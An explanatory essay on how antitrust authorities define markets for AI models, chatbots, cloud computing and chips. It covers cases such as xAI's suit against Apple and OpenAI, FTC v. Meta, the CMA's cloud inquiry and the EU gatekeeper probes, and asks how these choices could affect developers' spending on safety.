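# How market definition in AI antitrust cases affects incentives to invest in safety

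## What an antitrust market is and what safety investment means

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, restricts mergers, agreements and business conduct that weaken competition between firms. Before a court or authority can say whether competition has suffered, it usually has to decide which products compete with one another. The relevant market is the set of products and places that it treats as competing in a given case, and market definition is the process of choosing that set. This choice can strongly affect the outcome of a case. For example, a company with 60% of the sales of premium chatbots might have 5% of the sales of all software that helps people write, and only the higher share would concern an authority.

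Authorities now have to define markets for AI products, including foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses). The developers of these models also invest money, staff time and compute (chips and data-center capacity) in lowering the risk that the models do harm. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether tougher competition would increase or reduce this investment. Any effect of market definition on it is indirect, and comes from what the law forbids, permits or orders once the market is defined.

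### Why authorities draw markets

Antitrust authorities define markets mainly to find out whether a firm has market power, the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing too many customers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024), market definition is an intermediate tool for assessing market power, and the Commission can sometimes do without it. How much an authority needs it depends on the type of case.

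Merger review examines what a deal would change. The US Clayton Act prohibits a merger that may substantially lessen competition in any line of commerce in any section of the country, so the government needs to show likely harm in only one market. Markets can nest inside one another. *Market Definition*, a section of the 2023 Merger Guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives the example of a merger that monopolizes the world's food. The merger would lessen competition in food, baked goods, cookies, and premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies, and harm in any one of these markets would be enough to block it.

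Monopolization cases, which Europeans call abuse of dominance, concern power that a firm already has. Dominance is the European term for substantial market power, and it brings extra legal duties; the nearest US term is monopoly power. Current prices can be a poor basis for defining the market in these cases, because a monopolist has already raised its price to the point where a further rise would drive too many customers away. At that price, even poor substitutes look close. Economists call the mistake of including them in the market for that reason the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court put cellophane in the same market as other wrapping materials. To avoid it, the European Commission may start from the price that would prevail under effective competition. It accepts that the same product can therefore be in different markets in merger and dominance cases.

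Judging an agreement between rivals only sometimes requires defining a market. The Commission usually doesn't define one when the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, as with a cartel, but tends to define one when it judges an agreement by its effects. US law similarly distinguishes between the per se rule, under which some agreements are illegal without proof of a market, and the rule of reason, under which courts weigh harms against benefits. A court or regulator could therefore decide whether a pact between AI developers is legal without defining their market.

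### The hypothetical monopolist test

To test a proposed market boundary, economists imagine that one profit-seeking firm is the only present and future seller of every product inside it, and that no regulation limits the firm's terms. They assume that the terms of all products outside the boundary stay the same. If the firm would raise the price of at least one of its products by a small but significant amount, and keep it there, the group of products is a market. If so many customers would switch to something outside the group that the increase would be unprofitable, the group is too narrow. The analyst then adds the closest substitute and repeats the test.

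Suppose three firms sell coding assistants at $20 a month. If one of them raises its price by $1, it may lose many subscribers, most of them to the other two. An owner of all three would keep those customers, so it has more reason to raise the price than any of the three has alone. The increase could still be unprofitable if too many subscribers would switch to a free model on their own computer or go back to writing code unaided. Critical loss analysis calculates how many the owner could lose before the increase stops paying off. US agencies often use an increase of 5%, and the European Commission normally uses 5% to 10%. A merger can be unlawful even if the predicted price rise is well below 5%, because these figures are not thresholds of illegal harm.

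The test is harder to apply than it looks. US agencies count only customers' switching when they define a market and consider the responses of other suppliers later. The Commission will also widen a market if suppliers can quickly switch production, but only in specific cases. Data on how many sales a monopolist would lose are often missing. The Commission writes that in most of its cases the test is only a conceptual framework for interpreting other evidence.

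The price test does not work for free products, because a 5% increase on a price of zero is still zero. US agencies can instead ask about any worsening of terms, including quality, service, features or innovative effort. In its *Google Android* case, the Commission considered whether phone makers, users and app developers would abandon Android's app stores after a small but significant and lasting drop in quality. The EU's General Court accepted this reasoning in 2022 and did not require a precise measure of the drop. The Commission does not usually ask whether the drop would be profitable, so the quality test is looser than the price test, and careful analysts could more easily disagree about the result.

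Safety can count as part of a product's quality. The Commission includes security and privacy protection among the qualities that customers may weigh, and US enforcers have treated safety as something competition protects. According to *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC alleged that Sevita Health's $835 million purchase of a chain of care facilities would weaken the incentive to improve staffing, care standards and safety protocols. The FTC let the deal proceed on condition that more than 100 facilities were sold. Residents of a care home suffer from bad safety protocols themselves, but a chatbot developer that relaxed its checks against helping someone build a weapon might lose hardly any customers, because the victims would be other people. This is called external harm because it falls on people who are neither the seller nor its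 customers, and the seller does not pay for it. A market test based on customers' switching therefore takes very little account of such harm.

### Practical evidence, places and future products

Courts also look at practical signs of where a market lies. The standard list comes from *Brown Shoe*, a 1962 Supreme Court merger decision, and the Department of Justice still uses it. A judge asks whether the trade or the public sees the group of products as a separate business, whether the product has unusual features or uses, and whether it is made in special plants or sold by specialist dealers. The judge also considers whether the product has its own customers and price level, and whether its sales react strongly to price changes.

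These signs are useful in a young industry, where analysts have little price history. They can also lead lawyers to rely on how companies describe their markets, and both the US agencies and the Commission warn that companies use the word "market" more loosely than the law does.

Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies may rely on the *Brown Shoe* signs, the hypothetical monopolist test, or direct evidence of either market power or substantial competition between the merging firms. Any one of these can be enough. In *Market Mayhem*, a history of the US guidelines since 1968, Jacobson regrets the change, arguing that the versions from 1982 to 2010, which framed the question through the hypothetical monopolist test, gave market definition a valuable consistency that seemed to end in 2023. The complaint has some force for AI because a flexible method makes it harder for a developer to foresee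 how a court will define the market, although it also lets an agency act on products that change every few months.

In February 2025 the FTC announced that the guidelines would remain its framework for merger review, although the administration that wrote them had left office. The agency's chairman gave staff the same instruction in a memo, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025). *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports an FTC lawyer's remark that the agency finds them helpful for AI mergers because the field is so volatile. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) also describes them as still shaping enforcement. The FTC has also kept winning with narrow markets. In a case covered in Law360's *FTC's View Of Construction Adhesives Market Won The Day*, a New York federal court agreed that the agency was right to focus on retail sales of construction adhesives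 when it challenged a $725 million acquisition.

A market also has geographic boundaries. US agencies draw them around suppliers' locations when customers travel to the suppliers, or around customers' locations when sellers can set different terms for different areas. Transport costs, language, regulation and trade barriers can limit the market's area. The Commission requires conditions of competition within the area to be sufficiently similar. A company that sells worldwide does not necessarily compete in a worldwide market. For example, an AI model can answer a question from another continent at almost no extra cost, but it is not an option for customers whose government has blocked it.

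An antitrust market can include products that do not exist yet. When a merger threatens innovation, US agencies may define the market around what the research would produce if it succeeded. For example, Arnold & Porter report that in January 2026 a federal judge blocked Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, in a specialized heart-device market where US regulators had not yet cleared any product. By the same reasoning, an agency could assess a merger of two frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability available) based on the models they were still trying to build.

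### The layers of the AI industry

AI products reach their users through a chain of suppliers, and an antitrust case can concern any part of it. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe the chain as it was in 2024. Nvidia supplied most of the processing chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rented out computing power through their cloud services, and other companies gathered or owned training data. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral used these inputs to develop models. Applications such as chatbots and coding tools run on the models and need distribution, perhaps through a phone's operating system, a search engine or an office program. Some firms work on several layers. The economist Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, argues that lively competition among applications will not eliminate power over the models and inputs they depend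 on. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, are much less worried about that power, and they point out that many AI products may compete with products that contain no AI. Both positions imply that "the AI market" is too vague to be a relevant market.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the money, staff and compute that a developer commits, and the delay or forgone capability it accepts, to lower the risk of harm from its models.

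| Kind | Example | Main cost to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Biologists spend three weeks trying to get a new model to help them make a pathogen | Expert time, and often a later launch |
| Safeguards | A second model screens conversations for signs of a planned cyberattack | Compute for each conversation, and customers it blocks by mistake |
| Security | Engineers restrict access to the files that hold the trained model, so that thieves cannot copy it | Staff, and slower work for the company's own researchers |
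| Research | A team looks for ways to detect deception from a model's internal workings | Salaries and compute, with no product promised |
| Delay | Managers hold back a finished model for two months while engineers fix a fault | Lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead |
| Capability given up | Engineers leave virology papers out of the training data, and the model gets worse at harmless biology too | Customers who wanted that ability |

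A company's accounts would show only part of its safety investment. They would not show the revenue it lost by delaying a release or limiting a model's capabilities. Some of the spending they do show would happen anyway. A developer has commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, so a large security budget is weak evidence of concern for the public.

The kinds of safety investment also differ in how much they depend on rivals. A researcher's salary is about the same whether the company has one competitor or ten. But a two-month delay may do the company little harm when no rival is close, and a lot when three are about to launch. If antitrust cases do affect safety, the effect could therefore appear in release dates long before it appears in the number of safety staff.

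### From a market boundary to a safety budget

A market definition changes safety spending only if it affects the finding on market power, that finding has a legal consequence, the consequence changes the firm's situation, and the new situation gives its managers a reason to spend differently. Suppose a court holds that frontier chatbots are a separate market and that one developer has monopoly power in it. The court also finds that the developer illegally paid phone makers to shut out rival chatbots, and orders it to stop. The rivals appear on phones, and the developer starts to lose users. Its managers must then decide whether to test the next model for eight weeks or four.

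A narrow market does not prove market power. The European Commission treats market definition as a step that does not prejudge the outcome, and it then weighs possible entrants and other constraints from outside the market. A developer with a high share may still be unable to raise prices if a rival's better model is a few months away. When every plausible market leads to the same result, the Commission may leave the definition open.

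Market power without misconduct is generally lawful, so a finding of market power may have no legal consequence. European enforcers have to show significant market power and then illegal conduct, and Caffarra expected in early 2024 that they would struggle to do so in AI for some time. Even after a court rules, the dispute may remain unresolved for years. In November 2025, Meta won the FTC's case over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and the FTC has appealed.

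An order may also fail to change the firm's situation. Caffarra argues that more than a decade of European cases against the large digital platforms hardly changed their conduct, and that some cases ended in settlements with marginal commitments. A developer that keeps its customers, prices and lead after losing in court has no new reason to change its testing.

The step from the firm's situation to its safety spending is the most disputed. A developer that loses users to rivals might cut testing to launch sooner, or it might test more to win over cautious business customers. Safety regulation, the threat of lawsuits or its founders' beliefs might determine its safety budget regardless of what its rivals do.

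Firms can also react before any authority has made a finding. The Commission publishes its method partly so that companies can consider the likely market when planning acquisitions, joint ventures and agreements. A developer might drop a joint safety project because its lawyers fear how an authority would view it, even if no court ever defines a market.

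## Which AI models and chatbots compete in one market

The same AI model can serve several kinds of customer. A student talks to it for free, a software company rents it to run inside a product, and a bank's programmers use it to write code. Each would switch to a different alternative if the model got worse or more expensive. An antitrust authority could therefore define at least five markets for AI models, and more than one definition could be right because one market can sit inside another.

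### Five candidate markets

Users of consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok can try another within a minute. For factual questions, some would go back to a search engine, and the judge in *United States v. Google* considered chatbots emerging rivals to search when writing the order in that case. Far fewer would run a model on their own computer. Switching is harder when a chatbot has stored two years of someone's conversations or opens from a button on their phone. Many users pay nothing, so the test would have to use a drop in quality, such as slower answers or more advertising, instead of a price increase.

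Software companies buy model access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to a model and receive its answers. They pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Switching can be technically easy. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot with a general-purpose tool and only had to enter a new address, key and model name. A company with a working product must also test the new model on its own tasks, and it may have promised its customers that their data will stay in certain countries. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who keep paying double for Opus may do so because it works better or because switching is too much trouble, and an authority can't tell which from the price gap alone.

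Coding agents are programs in which a model writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. Their buyers could switch to another agent, build their own using a model's API, or give more of the work back to human programmers. The last option becomes less realistic as agents improve, because few companies would hire a programmer to avoid a 5% price increase on a tool that does a day's work overnight. A developer with a good model could launch a rival agent fairly quickly, but US agencies would count that only as possible entry.

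Some buyers want only the best model available. A research team working on a hard proof, for example, may gain nothing from a model that fails at the last step. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says many people, including its writer, still pay for the most intelligent model despite the progress of open-weight ones. It counts four substantive suppliers of API access to closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters. A market for frontier models would therefore have few sellers, but its boundary is hard to draw because a leading model may become ordinary within months.

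The broadest candidate market includes every model, even open-weight ones. A company that sorts complaints or summarizes invoices may need a model no better than last year's best, and it can run an open-weight model on rented chips or buy access from a company that hosts one. Manne and colleagues cite a 2024 interview with Susan Athey, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who thought that two or three open models of "high enough" quality could constrain the paid ones, though she added that someone would still have to find out how high that was.

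### How many customers a monopolist can afford to lose

The choice between a frontier-only market and a wider one depends on how many customers would leave after a price rise, and critical loss is the number at which the rise stops paying. Let X be the price rise as a fraction of the old price, and M the margin, the fraction of the price left after the cost of serving one more customer. Each sale earned M before the rise and earns M + X after it. If the seller loses a fraction L of its sales, its profit stays the same when (1 − L)(M + X) = M. Solving for L gives the critical loss:

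L = X / (X + M)

With a 60% margin, a 5% price rise is profitable if the seller loses less than about 7.7% of its sales (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60)).

Suppose one firm owned every closed frontier model and sold access to 1,000 software companies at $100 a month each. Serving one more company costs $40, so the firm earns $60 on each and $60,000 in all. If it raises the price to $105, it earns $65 on each customer that stays. All figures in this example are invented.

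| What customers can turn to | Customers lost | Monthly profit at $105 | Does the rise pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No usable open-weight model | 40 | 960 × $65 = $62,400 | Yes |
| An open-weight model a year behind | 60 | 940 × $65 = $61,100 | Yes |
| An open-weight model three months behind | 100 | 900 × $65 = $58,500 | No |

Closed frontier models are a market of their own in the first two cases but not in the third, where the analyst adds open-weight models to the group and runs the test again. The 60 customers who left for an open-weight model would now face a higher price there too. If only the other 40 still leave, the wider group is a market. But a company that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using its copy whatever the imaginary monopolist charges, paying only for chips and electricity. If enough customers could do this, even the wider group might fail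 the test.

The result also depends heavily on the margin. If serving a customer cost $70, the margin would be 30%, the critical loss would be 14.3%, and the price rise would be profitable even if the seller lost 100 customers. AI developers spend heavily on training, but most of that spending occurs before the first sale and does not belong in M, so a developer can lose billions of dollars a year and still have a high margin on each sale.

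Economists can check an estimate of lost customers against the margin. If a 5% price rise would drive away 10% of customers, a 5% cut would probably attract about 10% more, and profit in the example would rise from $60,000 to 1,100 × $55 = $60,500. A single developer would gain even more from a cut, because it would also take customers from the other closed developers. If developers still keep the price at $100, perhaps fewer customers would switch than the example assumes. Or compute may be so scarce that each new customer takes capacity from an existing one, in which case the real cost of serving a customer is above $40 and the real margin is below 60%. If developers are instead holding prices down to gain users, a price rise could be profitable for almost any group of products, and the test would make the market too narrow.

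### What the lag of open-weight models shows

The third row of the table is close to the situation at the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A customer that cannot use a Chinese model, perhaps because of a government contract, therefore has a noticeably worse open-weight alternative than one that can.

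Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models prepare more for the public tests. The private tests are probably a better guide for a business, because its own tasks are not in any public benchmark.

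The lag between open-weight and closed models has also changed enough over time to affect whether they belong in the same market. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An authority defining a market for language models would have had good reason to exclude open-weight models in 2023, but a much weaker reason by the end of 2024.

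All these figures measure how well models do on tests, not how many customers would switch if prices rose 5%. A company might stay with a closed model because of its security record or because staff know it, while another might leave for a weaker model that is cheap enough. Better evidence would come from what customers did after a real price change, an outage or a new release. Interconnects describes a pattern in which the cost of a task falls steeply once an open-weight model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Routine work can then move to open-weight models while the hardest work stays with the best closed models, even within the same company, so a market boundary between the two would divide that company's purchases.

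The moving frontier causes a deeper problem, because the test assumes that products outside the proposed market stay as they are. Suppose the monopolist raises its price in January and keeps it up for a year. If the product is the level of capability that the best closed model has in January, an open-weight model offers about the same by April, and customers can switch to it. If the product is whichever model is best at the time, open-weight models are still three months behind in April, and customers who need the best have no alternative. The same lag therefore supports a wide market under the first description and a narrow one under the second. Customers' behavior could help decide between them, since a company that moves to every new model within days is buying the frontier, while one that has used the same model for a year is buying a level of capability.

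A monopolist could also worsen its terms by releasing new models more slowly, which US agencies can treat as a loss of innovative effort. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, a delay of a few weeks would do it little harm, but after about three months customers would have an equal alternative. Three months is therefore roughly how long all the closed developers together could hold back their next models before open-weight ones caught up, whether they delayed to save money or to test for dangerous abilities.

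### The Texas case over chatbots on iPhones

In August 2025, two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X Corp. and the AI developer xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has since become SpaceXAI. The suit accused the defendants of conspiring to monopolize two markets, smartphones and generative AI chatbots, by building ChatGPT into the iPhone's software (Katz 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The second market is close to the consumer chatbot market described above. The plaintiffs want billions of dollars in damages.

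Apple asked the judge to dismiss xAI's lawsuit, calling the claims "speculation on top of speculation" and writing that it was widely known to be planning partnerships with other chatbots too (MacRumors, *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*, 2025). The point about partnerships addresses the charge that Apple shut rivals out, but it has little bearing on whether chatbots are a market.

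Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on November 13, 2025. He did not explain the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025), and CTV News reports that he warned against reading it as a judgment on the merits. He thought the issues better suited to summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. The ruling therefore did not define a chatbot market or approve the one in the complaint. Courts often postpone the question this way. In the US government's monopoly case against Apple, as the law firm Mintz (2025) explains, a judge found that the Justice Department had adequately alleged markets for smartphones and for high-end "performance" smartphones. The government still has to prove that those markets exist.

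On September 14, 2026, Pittman granted the Musk companies' request to dismiss their claims against Apple in the Texas case with prejudice, so they cannot bring those claims again. The companies did not disclose what Apple had agreed to, if anything. Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, points out that a voluntary dismissal is not a finding, so it gives no guidance about the smartphone market or the legality of the ChatGPT deal. OpenAI tried to see the terms, but the court ruled they were not relevant to the claims against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

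The monopolization claims against OpenAI remain. A jury trial first planned for October 2026 is now due in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. With Apple out of the case, the market dispute will probably center on what competes with ChatGPT. OpenAI would benefit from a broad definition that includes search engines and the assistants built into office software, while the plaintiffs would benefit from a narrow one. A verdict might not settle much for other developers, because juries usually answer short questions without giving reasons. If the jurors found that chatbots are a market, their verdict might not explain why they left search engines out.

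European regulators could regulate similar conduct without defining a market for chatbots. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on very large platforms that offer any of ten listed kinds of service, including virtual assistants. Constantin reports that the European Commission has never designated an assistant under the law. In April 2026 the Commission reviewed the act, found it well suited to the rise of AI and saw no need to amend it. Using the act avoids years of argument over which products are substitutes, but regulators still have to decide whether ChatGPT is a virtual assistant.

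### Chatbots and models in Microsoft/Inflection

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had considered both chatbots and models before the Texas case began. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had built its own foundation model and a chatbot called Pi, and took a license to its technology. The CMA looked at the effects on consumer chatbots and on foundation models separately, although Pi ran on Inflection's model. The division makes sense from the customers' side, since Pi's users and companies looking for a model to build on would have had different alternatives.

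The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor in both areas. Pi had a very small share of UK visits to chatbot websites and had not managed to keep its users or greatly increase their number. The decision therefore did not depend on the exact market boundaries, and it is a weak precedent for a case about a market leader.

Its treatment of Pi's personality may matter more for safety. Inflection designed Pi to be warm and emotionally perceptive, but Inflection's competitors did not regard this quality as a serious competitive constraint, which weighs against a separate market for such chatbots. Similarly, if a developer advertised its chatbot as the safest, safety would be one feature among many within a larger market unless many users refused to accept a less careful chatbot as a substitute.

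### A market that changed during the case

*FTC v. Meta* shows what can happen when a market changes faster than a court can decide a case. The FTC sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It alleged a market for apps that people use to keep up with friends and family, which it called personal social networking. That market included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, but not TikTok or YouTube, because people mostly use those to watch videos by strangers.

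In the FTC's case against Meta, which went to trial in 2025, Judge James Boasberg found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. He also had unusually direct evidence that users switched between apps. After India banned TikTok, and when the app was briefly unavailable in the United States, many of its users turned to Facebook and Instagram. When Meta's apps failed, users moved to TikTok. In an experiment for Meta, researchers paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram, and participants spent much of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube. In November 2025, Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube in Meta's market and ruled that the FTC had not proved monopoly power.

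The outcome depended on the date for which the FTC had to prove monopoly power. Because the FTC wanted an order about the future, it had to show that Meta had that power at the time of the ruling. Power in 2012, when Meta bought Instagram, or even in 2020, was not enough. The FTC appealed in January 2026. A reversal could affect how heavily changes in an industry count against a complaint filed before them.

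The problem is worse for AI. The Texas case will have taken about 19 months to reach a jury, and at the lag Raschka measured, open-weight models could catch up with the frontier of the day six times in that period. But the plaintiffs have an advantage the FTC lacked, because they seek damages for past harm. They can argue that the jury should consider the chatbots available in late 2024, when Apple built ChatGPT into its phones, rather than those in use in 2027.

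Evidence like that in the Meta case could also be useful for AI. Researchers could study what users switch to when a chatbot or API has an outage or a government blocks it, or they could pay people to give up their usual chatbot for a month. A short outage is a poor guide to how customers would respond to a lasting price rise, because a company may wait out a two-hour failure but would replace the same model if its price stayed too high for a year.

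### Whether to wait until the boundaries are clear

In comments for the International Center for Law & Economics, Manne and colleagues say they think authorities know too little about AI markets to define them yet. They argue that a definition should begin with who the customers are and whether AI changes a product enough to put it in a market of its own. A better spell-checker probably still competes with old spell-checkers, while a model that writes whole reports might not. Many products also mix AI with ordinary software and human work, and market shares can change suddenly after a technical breakthrough. Manne and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett, who argues that the effects of a business practice are especially uncertain in a young market, so early enforcement is likely to stop some practices that are harmless or even good for competition.

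They give ChatGPT as an example. In the years before it appeared, many people expected the companies with the most data to win in AI, and Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI. Yet ChatGPT had an estimated 60% of visits to online AI tools when they were writing. Model rankings now change often. In October 2026, according to Willison, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, ahead of models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. An authority that had defined a frontier market around the leading American companies a year earlier would have left out one of the strongest competitors.

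The same example can support the opposite view. A 60% share shows that a start-up could beat the giants, but it also means that one company had most of the visits, and people do not necessarily switch chatbots when another model tops a benchmark. Enforcers who want to act early fear that such leads will become difficult to reverse. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that "we are still reeling from the concentration that resulted from Web 2.0". Jonathan Kanter, who then led the Antitrust Division, warned that networks and feedback effects might let dominant firms control the new markets. On this view, the market's boundaries may become clear only once customers have few alternatives left, and an order is then much less likely to restore competition.

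*FTC v. Meta* gives some support to both skeptics and supporters of early action. Skeptics can point out that a market that looked settled in 2020 had changed a great deal by 2025 without a court order. Supporters can reply that the FTC let Meta buy Instagram in 2012 and, by the time it objected, could no longer prove the market definition its case required.

The harm from waiting for a clearer market boundary depends on the type of case. A merger is hard to undo once two companies have combined their staff and models, so the argument for acting on an imperfect boundary is fairly strong. An exclusive deal between a phone maker and a chatbot developer is easier to end later, and a monopolization case requires proof of market power that a new model could remove within months. The argument for waiting is stronger in these two types of case, though it weakens if the deal gives one chatbot several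 years of users whom its rivals could not reach.

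## Cloud computing and AI chips as separate markets

Authorities have reached more conclusions about the markets that supply AI developers than about the models themselves. The UK's CMA has found market power in cloud computing, and the European Commission has provisionally concluded that the two largest cloud services should face extra duties. In 2024 the Commission also found that Nvidia probably dominated an important market for data-center chips. But a developer that buys from a supplier with great market power may have very little market power itself.

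### Concentrated inputs, competing models

AI developers are among the customers for chips and rented servers, so an analyst who applies the hypothetical monopolist test to these inputs has to work out where developers would turn if prices rose. Take a hypothetical example with invented figures, in which one firm sells all the compute developers can use and compute makes up 40% of the cost of supplying a model. If the firm raises its price by 5%, every developer's costs rise by 2%. If developers compete so hard that their prices barely cover their costs, their prices also rise by about 2%. Customers have no reason to switch developers, because all the models now cost more, but a few give up on AI and total sales fall by 3%. The compute seller therefore loses 3% of its sales, well below the critical loss of 7.7% for a seller with a 60% margin, so the price increase is profitable. By contrast,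 a single developer that raised its price by 5% while the others held theirs might lose a third of its customers.

Compute can therefore have one powerful seller while five developers compete for thin profits. Conversely, if a dozen companies rented out the same chips but only one developer knew how to train a good model, the model market would be the concentrated one.

The two levels affect each other when one company sells at both. A cloud company with its own chatbot could charge rival developers more for compute, or make them wait for it, and pick up the users they lost. Economists call this foreclosure. An authority needs separate evidence that the rivals lack a good alternative supplier and that the cloud company would gain more from the extra chatbot users than it would lose in compute sales. Exclusive cloud deals between developers and their investors raise a similar concern.

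### The UK cloud investigation

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated cloud services from October 2023 to July 2025. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024. The CMA divided them into two markets, both covering the UK and the European Economic Area. The first is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which provides raw processing, storage and networking. The second is platform as a service (PaaS), which provides tools for building and running applications in the cloud.

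| Supplier | Share of IaaS, 2024 | Share of PaaS, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The CMA relied on evidence about profits and switching as well as market shares. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and fewer than 1% of customers changed supplier in a year. Suppliers charge fees for moving data out, and their services differ enough that a customer's staff may have to learn new skills to switch. The CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

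The CMA also found that Microsoft's market power in several software products, including Windows Server, harmed competition in cloud computing by weakening its two main rivals, AWS and Google. They could pay Microsoft more for some of these products than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers.

AI chips played only a small part in the decision. The CMA looked at "accelerated compute", meaning servers with the specialized chips needed for AI, and decided that it did not significantly affect competition in cloud infrastructure. Accelerated compute had few customers, mainly model developers, and was not a substitute for ordinary servers. A retailer that keeps its stock records on ordinary servers, for example, wouldn't move them to AI chips if ordinary servers became 5% more expensive.

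The finding of market power is therefore weak evidence about what an AI developer pays for ten thousand chips. A regulator that investigated accelerated compute alone might still find that market concentrated, since the CMA described Microsoft, AWS and Google as strong in it and other cloud suppliers as significantly weaker.

The CMA found that capital spending was one of the main barriers to entry. A new supplier of IaaS has to pay for data centers, networks and servers before it has customers, and much of that cost is sunk, meaning the supplier can't recover it by leaving the market. If a company spends $10 billion on data centers and could sell them for $4 billion, it risks $6 billion by entering. Larger suppliers also have lower average costs. The CMA accepted that the leaders' investment can benefit customers, but thought it might also deter rivals from entering or expanding. Investment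 in AI data centers could have both effects, because it adds to the supply of compute, which should lower its price, and raises the amount that a newcomer must spend to compete.

The investigators recommended that the CMA's board prioritize considering Microsoft and AWS for "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose specific rules of conduct on them. The CMA has since accepted voluntary commitments on its cloud concerns. The law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* describes this as "some closure" for issues that the communications regulator first examined in 2022. The legal consequence is milder than the finding might suggest, and the commitments address cloud services in general, although AI developers are unusual cloud customers.

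### The European gatekeeper investigations

The European Commission is trying to regulate the same two companies without defining a cloud market. Under the Digital Markets Act, it can designate a service as a gatekeeper, meaning an important gateway between businesses and their customers. In November 2025 it opened investigations of AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and a third into whether the act's existing duties work for the cloud (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

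Neither AWS nor Azure meets the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can still designate a service if the company has a significant impact, an entrenched position and control of an important gateway. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both qualify. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists among its reasons customers' high switching costs and the two companies' investment, which seems to have significantly outpaced competitors'. The Commission also called the companies' AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud. Eleven months earlier, the UK's CMA had found that AI played a limited role in that choice, though it expected the role to grow. The two regulators may have weighed similar evidence differently, or customers' priorities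 may have changed in the meantime.

*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was drafting the final designations and that the date could slip. On November 30, *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* (Dobler, 2026) reported that the Commission wanted to impose additional duties on the two services. Once designated, the companies would have six months to let customers move their data, make their services work with rivals' and stop favoring their own products, or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales. AWS objects that the EU's Data Act already regulates the cloud and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. If AWS is right about investment, the rules could make switching providers cheaper but leave Europe with less compute.

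### Nvidia's chips and Hugging Face

An authority that defines a market for AI chips has to decide whether to include processors that large technology companies design for themselves, such as those Google develops with Broadcom. AMD also sells direct alternatives to Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). A developer whose engineers have written years of software for Nvidia's chips would not rewrite it this month over a 5% price increase, but might do so before placing a two-year order. The width of the market can therefore depend on how much time the authority allows for switching.

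In December 2024, the European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a company whose software divides computing work among GPUs. It found that Nvidia probably held a dominant position in GPUs for data centers, but it imposed no conditions because Run:ai was small in the separate market for such software and customers had alternatives.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, is much larger. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would pay shareholders $11.9 billion and spend up to about $1 billion to retain staff (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, in Chinese). The site hosts more than 3 million models, and over 18 million developers use it.

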